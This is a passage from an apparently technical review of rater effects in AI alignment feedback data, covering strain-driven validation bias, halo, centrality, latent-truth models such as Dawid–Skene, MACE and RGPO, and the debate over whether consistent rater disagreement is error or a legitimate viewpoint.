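If strain affects 20% of judgements and raises the probability of choosing the validating answer by 0.15 in those cases, an even choice becomes 53 to 47 in that answer's favour. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those choices would learn a quality gap of 0.12 in favour of the validating answer. Training a language model on that reward can enlarge the effect, by an amount that depends on the penalty developers usually apply to keep the model close to its starting point. With a penalty weight of 0.1, for example, the odds of the validating answer over the other would rise by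 a factor of exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

More judgements would not remove the bias, because it shifts ratings in one direction. Shared working conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within groups is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured that correlation for RLHF raters.

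The arithmetic depends on strain changing raters' preferences, and the evidence for that is indirect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research and reporting on the psychological strain of content moderation and safety labelling, but acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about preference ranking. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content. Testing it would require companies' records of individual raters. Their planned pilot study would instead compare three training stages of one open model on 200 prompts. It could show whether their measures of emotional style work, but not whether strained raters caused the style.

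Even the companies' records might not show whether a rater's judgement had improved or worsened. A rater who has read hundreds of messages from people in crisis may be worn down, or may have learned that advice fails when it comes before acknowledgement. In both cases, the rater would increasingly prefer validation. An experiment that varied raters' working conditions could show that exposure to these messages caused the change, but somebody would still have to decide whether the earlier or the later judgement was better.

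### Halo

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that one judge's ratings of very different qualities in 137 aviation cadets were strongly correlated. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, the correlation of intelligence with physique was 0.51, with leadership 0.58 and with character 0.64. Thorndike thought the judge's general impression of a cadet had influenced every rating.

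A high correlation between ratings of different qualities does not prove that the rater caused it, because some qualities really do go together. Researchers call the overlap between the qualities themselves true halo, and the extra overlap that a rater adds illusory halo. Observed correlations are a poor guide to either. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes that varied widely in true halo, and only extreme differences in it reliably changed the correlations in their ratings.

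Halo can be separated from real correlation between qualities by having different people score each quality. *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) did this with 2,000 school essays. Four groups of 40 raters each scored one quality: development, organisation, voice or conventions such as spelling. A fifth group scored all four. The correlations between qualities ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 (average 0.54) when different raters scored each quality, and from 0.55 to 0.75 (average 0.67) when the same raters scored all four. Most of the correlation was therefore present without any single rater's halo, and scoring the qualities together raised the average by about 0.13.

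Ordinary rater severity may account for some of that 0.13. Each essay in the fifth group went to a randomly chosen pair of raters, and a harsh pair would lower all four of an essay's scores, which alone would make the qualities look more closely related. But raters in this group also agreed with one another slightly less on each quality, which normally weakens correlations.

A rater who believes that one quality determines the others is harder to deal with. Suppose raters J and K score four answers for accuracy and helpfulness, and both give 5, 4, 2 and 1 on each. J copied the accuracy scores to save time. K thought about each answer and believes that wrong information doesn't help anyone, however friendly the tone. The correlation between accuracy and helpfulness is 1 for both raters, and no statistic that uses only these scores can distinguish them, because the scores are identical. Another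 rater, who thinks that an answer with mistakes can still be useful, might give the same accuracy scores but 3, 5, 4 and 2 for helpfulness, which lowers the correlation to 0.42.

Separate scoring helps somewhat here. If J and K scored only helpfulness, J would have no accuracy score to copy, while K would still check the facts. But a rater who relies on a general impression could still use it to score a single quality. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, note that illusory halo can persist under separate scoring if the same feature influences all the raters.

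Eckes and Jin also say that halo can occur when one salient feature, such as legible handwriting or a strong voice, dominates a rater's judgment. Handwriting has nothing to do with the quality of an argument, so its influence is easy to call an error. But accuracy is relevant to helpfulness, and how much it should affect the score depends on what "helpful" means.

Separate scoring is expensive, so Eckes and Jin tested a model that looks for illusory halo in ordinary data. It sorts raters into two classes:

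$$\ln\frac{P(x_{nij}=k)}{P(x_{nij}=k-1)} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - (1-h_j)(\delta_i + \tau_{ik}) - h_j\tau^*_k$$

For a normal rater, *h*<sub>j</sub> is 0, and each criterion has its own difficulty and thresholds. For a halo rater, *h*<sub>j</sub> is 1, so the criteria no longer differ and one set of thresholds, *τ*\*<sub>k</sub>, applies to all of them. If accuracy is harder than coherence, a normal rater will usually give higher scores for coherence, while a halo rater will tend to give similar scores for both. If all the criteria are equally hard, the model predicts the same scores for both kinds of rater and can't separate them.

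In simulations, the model classified over 99% of raters correctly. On real essays from two German-language exams, it fitted no better than the basic many-facet model, though it flagged three of the 12 raters in one exam as possible cases of illusory halo. The model has no class for a rater like K and would probably group K with J.

Sunkavalli's results show how much a measurement of halo can depend on the comparison. He calculated how strongly each rater's residuals correlated across criteria. The average was 0.26 for the AI raters on the Portuguese essays and 0.15 for trained human raters on English ones, which suggested that the AI raters had more halo. But when he had AI raters score the English essays on the same criteria as the humans and fitted one model to all the raters, the humans showed more halo. On one set of essays, the median AI rater had a halo of 0.19 and the two humans had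 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the median AI rater had 0.37 and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

The human raters' estimated halo rose from between 0 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59 when the AI raters were added to the model, although the human scores had not changed. This is probably because the AI raters greatly outnumbered the humans and so largely determined each essay's estimated quality. A human who thought more highly of an essay than the AI raters did would then have positive residuals on every criterion, which this method counts as halo. The same could happen to a dissenter. If E scored answer 6 on several criteria and thought well of it overall, most of E's scores would be above the majority's, and E would appear to have halo even after judging each criterion with care.

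For AI raters, an easy version of Lai's design is to request each score separately. Sunkavalli tried this with six models and 125 essays, and the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The models still saw the whole essay each time, so the halo that disappeared had come from scoring the criteria together.

### Centrality

One way to model centrality is to let each rater have separate thresholds, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did with OpenAI's summaries. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, used a simpler model that multiplies a common set of thresholds by one number per rater, *ω*<sub>j</sub>:

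$$\ln\frac{P(x_{nij}=k)}{P(x_{nij}=k-1)} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_i - \omega_j\tau_k$$

A weight above 1 spreads a rater's thresholds out and so makes middle scores more common.

Without such a term, analysts can correlate a rater's residuals with the model's expected scores. A rater who shows centrality gives good work lower scores than expected and poor work higher ones, so the correlation is negative. Jin and Eckes (2022) found infit unsuitable for identifying centrality, partly because its results depend on how much the criteria differ in difficulty.

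Eckes and Jin applied the model to the 18-rater German exam. The weights ranged from 0.69 to 1.44. Accounting for them moved candidates by an average of four places in the ranking, and by 24 at most. If a course had admitted only the top 20, three of them would have missed out under the model that corrected for severity alone.

The rater with the highest weight shows why the label needs checking. This rater's scores averaged 4.52 on a scale from 2 to 5, so at least half must have been 5s. The rater used a narrow part of the scale, but at the top rather than in the middle. The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only 60 scores.

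AI raters may use the scale narrowly too. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese data, they scored the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points above the human scores, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Chance errors in the human scores exaggerate these figures. His more careful test on English essays found the pattern in only two of four sets.

Raters can also be especially harsh at one point on the scale. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a 2026 conference paper, models raters who are especially severe or lenient about particular scores, and finds that these tendencies affect who passes and fails. Ignoring them also biases estimates of the raters' overall severity. A rater who rarely awards the lowest passing score may misunderstand it or believe that a pass should require more.

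Middling scores also have several possible explanations. Suppose a rater gives a 3 to both answers about the solo climb. The rater may not care, or may be unsure and want to avoid a large mistake. Linacre describes another possibility, "playing it safe", in which a rater tries to stay close to other raters' scores. But the rater may also have thought hard about the climber's freedom and safety and decided that each answer gets one of them right, in which case 3 is an accurate score.

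The rater's other scores can help in interpreting the middle ones. Someone who gives answer 1 a 5 and answer 4 a 1, but answers 5 and 6 a 3, is willing to use the whole scale when the quality is clear. The 3s could still reflect either indifference to the topic or a balanced view of it. The centrality model uses one weight for all of a rater's scores, so it can't represent a rater who uses the middle of the scale on only some topics. If a rater has moderate views on most of the material, the model will estimate a high weight and treat a 4 from that rater as stronger approval than the rater meant to give.

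## How is a rater's competence estimated when nobody knows the right answer?

Correcting for severity still leaves a random rater like C with as much weight as a careful one like A, so analysts also need to estimate competence. Most alignment data have no answer key to measure competence against, so several models estimate the key and the raters' competence together. They treat raters who agree with the estimated key as more competent, and give those raters more weight when estimating the key. This is circular, but it can work when most raters are competent and make their mistakes independently, because they then agree on correct answers more often than on mistakes. However, people who share a minority value also agree with each other, and the models have to account for that agreement too.

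### An ideal score, a shift and a spread

Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, divide scoring into two stages. First, each piece of work has an ideal score *ξ*, the score that a perfectly reliable rater with no severity would give it. Second, each rater reports the ideal score imperfectly. The probability that rater *r* gives the score *k* is

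$$P(X_r = k \mid \xi) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(k - \xi - \varphi_r)^2}{2\psi_r^2}\right)$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The analyst computes the right side for every score on the scale, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The shift *φ*<sub>r</sub> is the rater's severity, with the opposite sign to the Rasch model's, so a severe rater has a negative shift. The spread *ψ*<sub>r</sub> measures unreliability, and a rater with a small spread nearly always gives the score closest to *ξ* + *φ*<sub>r</sub>.

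The team fitted the model to a mathematics test in Florida, where 38 raters scored written answers by 557 ten- and eleven-year-olds. On three of the questions, Rater 13 had a shift of −0.07 and a spread of 0.43, and Rater 16 had a shift of −0.25 and a spread of 0.72. If an answer deserves a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, the formula implies that Rater 13 gives it a 3 about 87% of the time, while Rater 16 gives it a 3 only 52% of the time and a 2 another 32% of the time. Correcting Rater 16's scores for severity would barely help, because the main problem is the spread.

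### Ten ratings of one answer

The ideal score also corrects a flaw in how the many-facet Rasch model uses repeated ratings. Each answer on an exam is one piece of evidence about the student's ability, just as each output is one piece of evidence about the ability of an AI system being tested. When ten raters score the same answer, the model treats their ratings as ten separate pieces of evidence. Its estimate of the student's ability therefore keeps getting more precise as raters are added, even if the student answers nothing else.

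A simplified calculation with averages shows roughly how large the error is. If a system's answers vary around its true level with a variance of 1, and raters' errors also have a variance of 1, the average of ten ratings of one answer has an error variance of 1 + 1/10 = 1.1. An analyst who treated the ten ratings as independent would get 2/10 = 0.2. In the hierarchical model, adding raters cannot reduce the uncertainty below what would remain if every answer were scored without error.

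The Florida results follow this pattern. Patz and colleagues give 95% intervals for the ability of five students, which averaged 2.47 logits wide with three questions and two ratings per answer. With 11 questions, the average width fell to 1.71. Tripling the ratings per answer, from two to six, then reduced it only to 1.69. A developer deciding which of two systems is better should therefore usually pay for ratings of new outputs before more ratings of the old ones.

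The model infers the ideal score from the raters' pooled scores, so a rater's estimated competence depends on who else is on the panel. Patz and colleagues describe the ideal score as "essentially a 'consensus rating'". In the first analysis, Rater 36 had a spread of 0.05 and looked almost perfect. When the team added ratings that other people had made under two other ways of dividing up the work, Rater 36's spread rose to 0.37, still lower than most of the panel's. Rater 36's own 557 scores were the same in both analyses. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign that Rater 36 disagreed with the added raters.

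### Separate criteria for each score

DeCarlo, Kim and Johnson (2011), in *A Hierarchical Rater Model for Constructed Responses*, kept the ideal score but replaced the second stage with a model from signal detection theory, which studies how observers tell a signal from noise. Molenaar, Uluman and colleagues (2021), in *The Hierarchical Rater Thresholds Model for Multiple Raters and Multiple Items*, write it in this form, simplified here to a single item:

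$$\ln\frac{P(X_r \geq k)}{P(X_r < k)} = \lambda_r\,\xi - \tau_{rk}$$

The detection parameter *λ*<sub>r</sub> measures how strongly the rater's scores respond to the ideal score, and *τ*<sub>rk</sub> is the rater's own criterion for giving a score of *k* or more. Because each score has its own criterion, the model can describe a rater who is strict only about the top mark, which a single shift cannot. It can also represent careless raters by setting *λ*<sub>r</sub> to 0, which means their scores don't depend on the work, whether they are random like C's or fixed like D's.

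### Confusion matrices

Safety labels such as "harmful" and "acceptable" are categories rather than points on a scale, and the usual model for them comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers made errors in patients' records when the true answers were unavailable.

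In their model, each rater has a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true label and one column for each label the rater might give. The entry *C*<sub>tk</sub> for rater *j* is the probability that this rater gives the label *k* when the true label is *t*. The model also has a prevalence *π*<sub>t</sub>, the share of outputs whose true label is *t*. If raters make their errors independently, and rater *j* gave output *i* the label *y*<sub>ij</sub>, the probability that the output's true label is *t* is

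$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

This equation requires the confusion matrices, but estimating them requires the true labels. Dawid and Skene therefore use the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates the probabilities of the true labels from the current matrices. The maximization step re-estimates the matrices and the prevalence, treating those probabilities as fractional counts. The likelihood never decreases from one round to the next, but the algorithm may converge to a local maximum instead of the best overall solution.

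### One round by hand

Five new raters label eight new answers as good or poor. Answers 1 and 2 are clear and correct, and answers 3 and 4 are muddled and wrong. The other four reply to users who are planning something legal but dangerous. Answers 5 and 6 state the risks and then help, while answers 7 and 8 refuse and press the user to give up the plan.

| Raters | Answers 1, 2 | Answers 3, 4 | Answers 5, 6 | Answers 7, 8 |
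|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, M, N | good | poor | good | poor |
| P, Q | good | poor | poor | good |

P and Q hold rater E's view that protecting the user comes first. The algorithm commonly starts by setting each answer's probability of being good to its share of "good" votes. This probability is 1 for answers 1 and 2, 0 for answers 3 and 4, 0.6 for answers 5 and 6, and 0.4 for answers 7 and 8.

The maximization step comes first. The eight probabilities add up to 4, so the expected number of good answers is four and their estimated prevalence is 4/8 = 0.5. L called answers 1, 2, 5 and 6 good, and their probabilities add up to 3.2, so the estimated probability that L recognises a good answer is 3.2/4 = 0.8. P called answers 1, 2, 7 and 8 good, which gives 2.8/4 = 0.7. Because the table is symmetrical, each rater's estimated probability of recognising a poor answer is the same as for a good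 one.

In the expectation step, these figures replace the vote shares. For answer 5, three raters with a competence of 0.8 said "good" and two with a competence of 0.7 said "poor":

$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{0.8^3 \times 0.3^2}{0.8^3 \times 0.3^2 + 0.2^3 \times 0.7^2} = \frac{0.04608}{0.05} = 0.92$$

A 60% majority has become 92% certainty after one round. In the next round, P and Q are being compared with a more confident key, so their competence falls further. The weight of a vote in this model is the log-odds of the rater's competence, which makes it easy to follow how much influence P has left:

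| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence of L, M and N | – | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Competence of P and Q | – | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weight of P's vote as a share of L's | 1 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Probability that answer 5 is good | 0.60 | 0.92 | over 0.999 | 1 |

If L then called a ninth answer good and P and Q called it poor, a majority vote would label it poor. With the figures from round 2, the model gives a 95% probability that it is good, because L's rating outweighs the other two.

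A rater who tossed a coin would get a competence of 0.5. Yet P and Q gave the same label all eight times, which two coin-tossers would do once in 256 attempts. The model does not use this agreement, because it assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. The arithmetic also does not favour L's view of risk over P's, since L would have ended at 0.5 if there had been three raters like P and two like L. Ivey's NUTMEG drops the assumption that all raters share one answer key.

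### Copying the truth or "spamming"

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, proposed a simpler model for online crowdwork, where some people click quickly to earn more. For each item, rater *j* either copies the true label, with probability *c*<sub>j</sub>, or "spams", which means drawing a label from a personal distribution *s*<sub>j</sub> that ignores the content:

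$$P(y_{ij} = k \mid T_i = t) = c_j\,\mathbf{1}[k = t] + (1 - c_j)\,s_{jk}$$

The term **1**[*k* = *t*] is 1 if the rater's label is the true one and 0 otherwise. C and D both fit this description. C's personal distribution is spread over all the scores, while D's puts all its probability on 4.

MACE assumes that a rater who tries is always right, so it cannot represent an honest mistake. Hovy and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, but they assume it to keep the model simple enough to fit without known answers. As a result, every label that differs from the inferred key has to be spam. In the worked example, P and Q match the final key on half of the answers. A rater who chooses evenly between the two labels when spamming matches it with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)/2, which equals one half only if *c* is 0. MACE would therefore classify all eight answers from P and Q as spam, including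 the four on which they agreed with everybody.

MACE works well on tasks that have right answers. Hovy and colleagues tested it on three language tasks for which experts had supplied the answers: choosing the meaning of a word, judging whether one statement follows from another, and putting events in order. The competences estimated by its best version correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with raters' actual accuracy. Each rater's average kappa with the others correlated with accuracy at 0.80 and 0.70 on two of the tasks, but at only 0.13 on the word-meaning task. MACE improved the labels less, recovering 93%, 94% and 99% of the correct ones, against 90%, 93% and 99% for majority voting.

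### Reliability scores in preference training

Dawid and Skene's model is now part of a method for training language models. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) object that standard training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model to favour the chosen answer in each pair over the rejected one.

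RGPO first converts every judgement into one of three labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. It assumes that each pair has a latent true preference, which takes one of the same three values, and uses EM to estimate a 3 × 3 confusion matrix for each rater. A rater's reliability is the average of the three diagonal entries, the probabilities of giving the true label:

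$$q_j = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(C^{(j)}_{\text{first, first}} + C^{(j)}_{\text{tie, tie}} + C^{(j)}_{\text{second, second}}\right)$$

Under this average, a rater who never declares a tie has a middle entry of 0, and so can't score above 0.67 even if they pick the inferred winner every time there is one. The average score in the MultiPref dataset was 0.65. Some raters scored below 0.4, and Huang and colleagues found that this was mainly because these raters had labelled very few pairs, so a low score may be weak evidence of how carefully someone worked.

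Pairs whose inferred label is a tie are dropped. For each of the others, let *p* be the share of the votes for the first answer, ignoring ties and weighting each vote by the rater's reliability. The method measures how evenly the votes are split with the entropy *H*, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote, and turns it into a weight *w*:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p), \qquad w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

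The weight multiplies the pair's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, so pairs with a higher weight change the model more. Tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The *λ* here is not the detection parameter above, and is normally set to 1. The formula gives a unanimous pair a weight of 0.88, a 3–2 split between equally reliable raters 0.51, and an even split 0.50.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on 10,461 pairs from MultiPref and 11,824 from HelpSteer2, training two small open models with DPO and its variants SimPO and IPO. The table gives the percentage of the models' answers that beat an older GPT-4 model's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, as judged by an AI rater and corrected for answer length. Each cell shows the result without RGPO, then with it.

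| Data | Method | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 50.8 → 52.0 |
| MultiPref | SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 73.1 → 80.1 |
| MultiPref | IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 54.6 → 55.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 44.3 → 46.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 31.0 → 38.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 |

All 12 results improved, as did ten of 12 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests. The HelpSteer2 gains look less impressive next to the models' results before any of this training, 30.3 for Llama and 49.1 for Qwen. All three Qwen models trained on HelpSteer2 with RGPO were still below 49.1, so on this benchmark the method only reduced the damage from training.

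It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowing which raters are reliable. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama on MultiPref with DPO, the weights alone raised the win rate from 35.6 to 35.8, and the inferred preferences alone raised it to 37.5. But inferring the preferences also removes many more pairs as ties: 29% of MultiPref instead of 12%, and 32% of HelpSteer2 instead of 12%. Discarding close votes might raise the win rate regardless of who cast them. They compared RGPO with a simpler filter, which removed ratings that the raters themselves had marked as unsure and reached 36.1, but that filter removed only 4% of the ratings, so the comparison is not like for like. Small differences also need caution, because changing *λ* between 0.5 and 3 moved the win rate between 36.1 and 39.1 with no clear trend.

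### Six positions in place of raters

MultiPref records which of its 227 raters gave each rating, but HelpSteer2 does not. For HelpSteer2, Huang and colleagues therefore used a rating's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater's identity. They treated the first rating of every pair as coming from one "rater", the second as coming from another, and so on up to six.

They acknowledge that these positions don't recover anyone's identity, but argue that the positions still capture real differences in how people rated. Their evidence is that reliability scores range from 0.48 to 0.70 across positions, that positions differ in their average scores and in how far apart they place the two answers, and that training improved.

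NVIDIA's collection method could explain the first two findings. Its team added two ratings when the first ones differed widely, so if the list follows the order of collection, the fourth and fifth positions contain mainly ratings of contested answers. Huang and colleagues found a larger gap between the scores of paired answers in these two positions than in the first three, which fits this explanation. Patz and colleagues mention the same danger in exam marking, where the existence of a second rating can be a clue to the quality of the first.

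Huang and colleagues also write that their scores allow for difficulty, so that a rater who sees many ambiguous pairs isn't penalised, but their equations have no term for a pair's difficulty. In the worked example, if L had labelled only answers 5 to 8 and judged them the same way, L's competence in the first round would have been 0.6 instead of 0.8.

On HelpSteer2, the score measures how often the ratings in one position match the inferred preferences. It combines ratings from many people and also depends on the kinds of pairs that reach that position, so it can't show that any particular person is careless, unskilled or a dissenter. The improvement in training would be better evidence if shuffling the positions within each pair removed it, but the paper reports no such test.

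### Does the method need one right answer?

Huang and colleagues qualify their central assumption by describing the latent preference as a statistical summary of diverse and sometimes conflicting judgements. They write that it "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer".

The calculations still treat it as the correct answer. A rater's reliability is the probability of matching it, so a dissenter loses influence just as P and Q did. It also decides which answer the model learns to prefer. In one of the paper's examples, a request for ways to keep food warm, two raters preferred the first answer and two preferred the second. RGPO declared the first answer the winner. Such a pair gets a low weight, but by the printed formula that weight is at least 0.50, so the pair pushes the model towards the first answer more than half as hard as a unanimous vote would.

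Reducing the weight further would make the model learn less from the pair without teaching it the other two raters' preference. It didn't improve performance either. When the team used 1 − *H* itself as the weight, which gave evenly split pairs zero weight, the win rate was 35.5, about the same as ordinary DPO. To respect the caveat, the method would need to preserve the raters' disagreement, for example by training the model to favour each answer about as often as the raters did.

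## Is a lasting difference between raters an error or a point of view?

Rater E, who preferred the answer that refused to help with a solo climb, would probably make the same choice next month. The rater models described so far treat steady differences like this as severity, misfit or a lack of competence. Organisational psychologists have argued since at least 2000 over whether such differences are errors. Their raters are supervisors who score employees' work, usually without an answer key.

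### The dispute over job ratings

In research on job performance, interrater reliability is the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996), a meta-analysis by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, found an average of 0.52 for overall job performance. If all disagreement between supervisors is error, 52% of the variance in one supervisor's ratings reflects performance and 48% is error.

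Counting more of the disagreement between raters as error makes a hiring test look better. Researchers judge a test by correlating applicants' results with their later job ratings. Errors in the ratings lower this correlation, so researchers divide it by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Reliability is lower when more of the disagreement counts as error. An observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.42 if the reliability is 0.52, but only 0.36 if it is 0.69.

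Murphy and DeShon argued in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000) that the correlation between two raters equals their reliability only if the raters are interchangeable, like two versions of the same exam. Supervisors are not interchangeable, because they hold different positions, have different relationships with the employee, see different parts of the work and may have political motives. Murphy and DeShon concluded that variance associated with raters is not random measurement error. They also showed that the correlation can underestimate reliability or overestimate it. For example, two supervisors with the same prejudice would agree with each other and both be wrong.

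Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones defended the correlation in the same issue of the journal, in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability* (2000). They argued that reliability concerns whether another rater would give the same ratings, so one rater's leniency, halo, passing moods and random slips must all count as error. They treated whether ratings capture real performance as a separate question, about validity, and accused Murphy and DeShon of confusing the two. They also argued that if the objection held, neither classical test theory nor generalizability theory could be used for job ratings or for many other measures in the social sciences. Murphy and DeShon replied in *Progress in psychometrics* (2000) that psychometrics had advanced, and that a measurement model should match a theory of how people produce the scores.

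Suppose one supervisor sees an employee with clients and another sees the same employee managing deliveries. Half of the variance in each supervisor's ratings reflects general performance, 30% reflects performance in the setting that supervisor sees, and 20% is random. The two supervisors' ratings then correlate at 0.5, while two ratings by the same supervisor correlate at 0.8. The 30% is error if the firm wants to know how good its employees are in general, but if it is choosing someone to handle clients, it needs the information in the first supervisor's 30%.

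Schmidt and his colleagues are right that 0.5 is the answer to a legitimate question, but that doesn't make the rest of the variation in ratings worthless. A supervisor's consistency doesn't prove that this variation has value either, because a supervisor who favours a friend will do so in each rating. The 1996 meta-analysis found that supervisors agree with themselves more than with each other, as both sides would expect.

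### Evidence from outside the ratings

Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008), in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*, looked for evidence that could decide between the two views. They studied programmes in which a manager's boss, peers and subordinates all rate the manager. The traditional model treats a rating as the sum of a true score, a bias specific to the source (boss, peer or subordinate) and random error. Their alternative, which they call the ecological perspective, holds that people notice what matters for their own dealings with someone. A boss and a subordinate need different things from the same manager, and they see the manager do different things.

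Ratings alone can fit either account of a lasting difference between raters, error or point of view. Lance and colleagues analysed 520 managers, each rated by a boss, one peer, one subordinate and themselves on three qualities, such as leading people. Ratings of different qualities from the same source correlated at 0.81 on average, while ratings of the same quality from different sources correlated at only 0.18. Each source may have let an overall impression distort its ratings of every quality (a halo error), or each may have had a well-founded general view of a different side of the manager.

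The accounts differ in what they predict about other measures of performance. If the differences between sources are pure bias, they should be unrelated to those measures. Lance and two co-authors tested this in 1992 with 261 US Air Force mechanics, using mechanical aptitude, technical school grades, job knowledge and experience. Eight of the 16 correlations were statistically significant in the predicted direction, when chance alone would produce about one. A later study of 1,017 people in six other Air Force specialities gave much the same result.

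Stronger evidence comes from a study of 440 executive MBA students, in which subordinates' distinctive view of a student correlated most strongly with measures of leadership skill, and peers' view with measures of interpersonal skill. A general impression shared by everyone could not easily explain this difference.

These results show that some of the difference between sources is informative, but not how much. They also compare only people in different roles, and Lance and colleagues acknowledge that two peers or two supervisors also differ consistently from each other. Their preferred reliability estimate, which averaged 0.89 for the 520 managers, is therefore generous. It counts nearly everything systematic in a rating as reliable, including the effect of a rater's grudge against a manager.

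A study of parents' and teachers' reports of attention problems in children found that differences between the two groups' reports persisted over three months. The researchers inferred that the children behaved differently at home and at school. That may be true, but a parent can also easily hold a mistaken opinion for three months.

### How much of the rater variance is reliable?

Both extremes look wrong, so Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, tried to estimate a figure in between. In their first sample, 244 supervisors at a British manufacturer had rated 392 managers. Differences between the managers accounted for 49.7% of the variance in overall scores, and effects involving the supervisors accounted for 49.9%. Counting all the supervisor variance as error gives a reliability of 0.50, close to the 1996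 average.

To estimate how much of it was sensitivity to real differences in performance, Jackson and colleagues turned to assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates do several exercises. Two studies of such centres had attributed 33.5% and 38.1% of the variance in ratings to differences in how candidates performed across the exercises. Applying the larger figure to the supervisors gives

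$$0.497 + 0.381 \times 0.499 \approx 0.69$$

In a second sample, of 342 managers from various firms, the same step raised reliability from 0.49 to 0.66.

The calculation shows how much the answer depends on a number that nobody has measured for supervisors. The 38.1% comes from assessment centres, where designers make the exercises differ on purpose and assessors are trained in a standard procedure. It was a share of all the variance in those ratings, but Jackson and colleagues use it as a share of the supervisor variance. They also apply it to general differences in leniency, although seeing an employee in another setting would more naturally explain why a supervisor rates particular people higher or lower. They call the result a theoretical estimate and propose an experiment in which every rater judges people in every setting, to separate the effect of the setting from that of the rater.

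Other evidence suggests that setting matters. Jackson and colleagues cite provisional reliabilities of about 0.80 from studies in fields such as healthcare and occupational safety, where two raters typically watched the same person at the same time. Those jobs may be easier to rate, so this figure is only loosely comparable with 0.52.

This explains only part of the problem in alignment data. Supervisors can disagree because they saw different behaviour, but A and E read the same two answers. A lasting difference between them must come from what they notice, know or value.

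### Schools of thought among essay readers

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, published by the US Educational Testing Service, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade the same 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers set no common standard because they wanted to see how educated people differ when nobody tells them what to value.

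The readers disagreed a great deal. 94% of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and the median correlation between two readers was 0.31. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with others in their own field, which suggests that each profession did not simply have its own standard.

To look for shared standards, the researchers used factor analysis, which searches a table of correlations for groups that move together. Analysts usually apply it to tests, but the researchers applied it to the readers. In the worked example of Dawid and Skene's model, raters L, M and N gave identical labels, so their correlations with one another are 1, and the same is true of P and Q. The correlation between L and P is 0, because they agreed on the four clear answers and disagreed on the four about dangerous plans. Factor analysis would put L, M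 and N in one group and P and Q in another. The agreement between P and Q, which Dawid and Skene's model ignored, would count as evidence of a shared view.

Diederich and colleagues found a substantial core of agreement on general merit and five "schools of thought", which gave special weight to ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording, and what the researchers called flavour. More than half of the variability in grades fell outside both the core and the schools, and they describe it as random variation or the preferences of individual readers. Factor analysis can detect a point of view only if several readers share it, so it puts a reader with a careful but unique standard in the same category as one who grades at random.

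Groups can also appear by chance when there are few essays. In an earlier study for the same organisation, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) found three weak groups among 20 readers of 38 essays and warned that they might be accidental. The correlation between two unrelated readers typically differs from zero by about 0.17 with 38 essays, but only by about 0.06 with 300, so the five schools in the later study are much less likely to be due to chance.

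Diederich then turned the factors into a scoring scale with eight criteria, each scored on five points, weighted and added up. Haswell (2014), in *Paul B. Diederich?*, a review of Diederich's collected writings, reports that researchers used the scale for more than two decades. Critics, including Haswell, called the 1961 study reductive. Haswell now thinks the criticism was partly unfair, because Diederich meant the scale as a common vocabulary to help teachers resolve their differences.

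A scale of this kind includes every school's criteria, but somebody has to choose the weights. If ideas count three times as much as mechanics, a reader who cares most about mechanics can score every criterion as the others do and still object to the total.

### Severity that depends on the content

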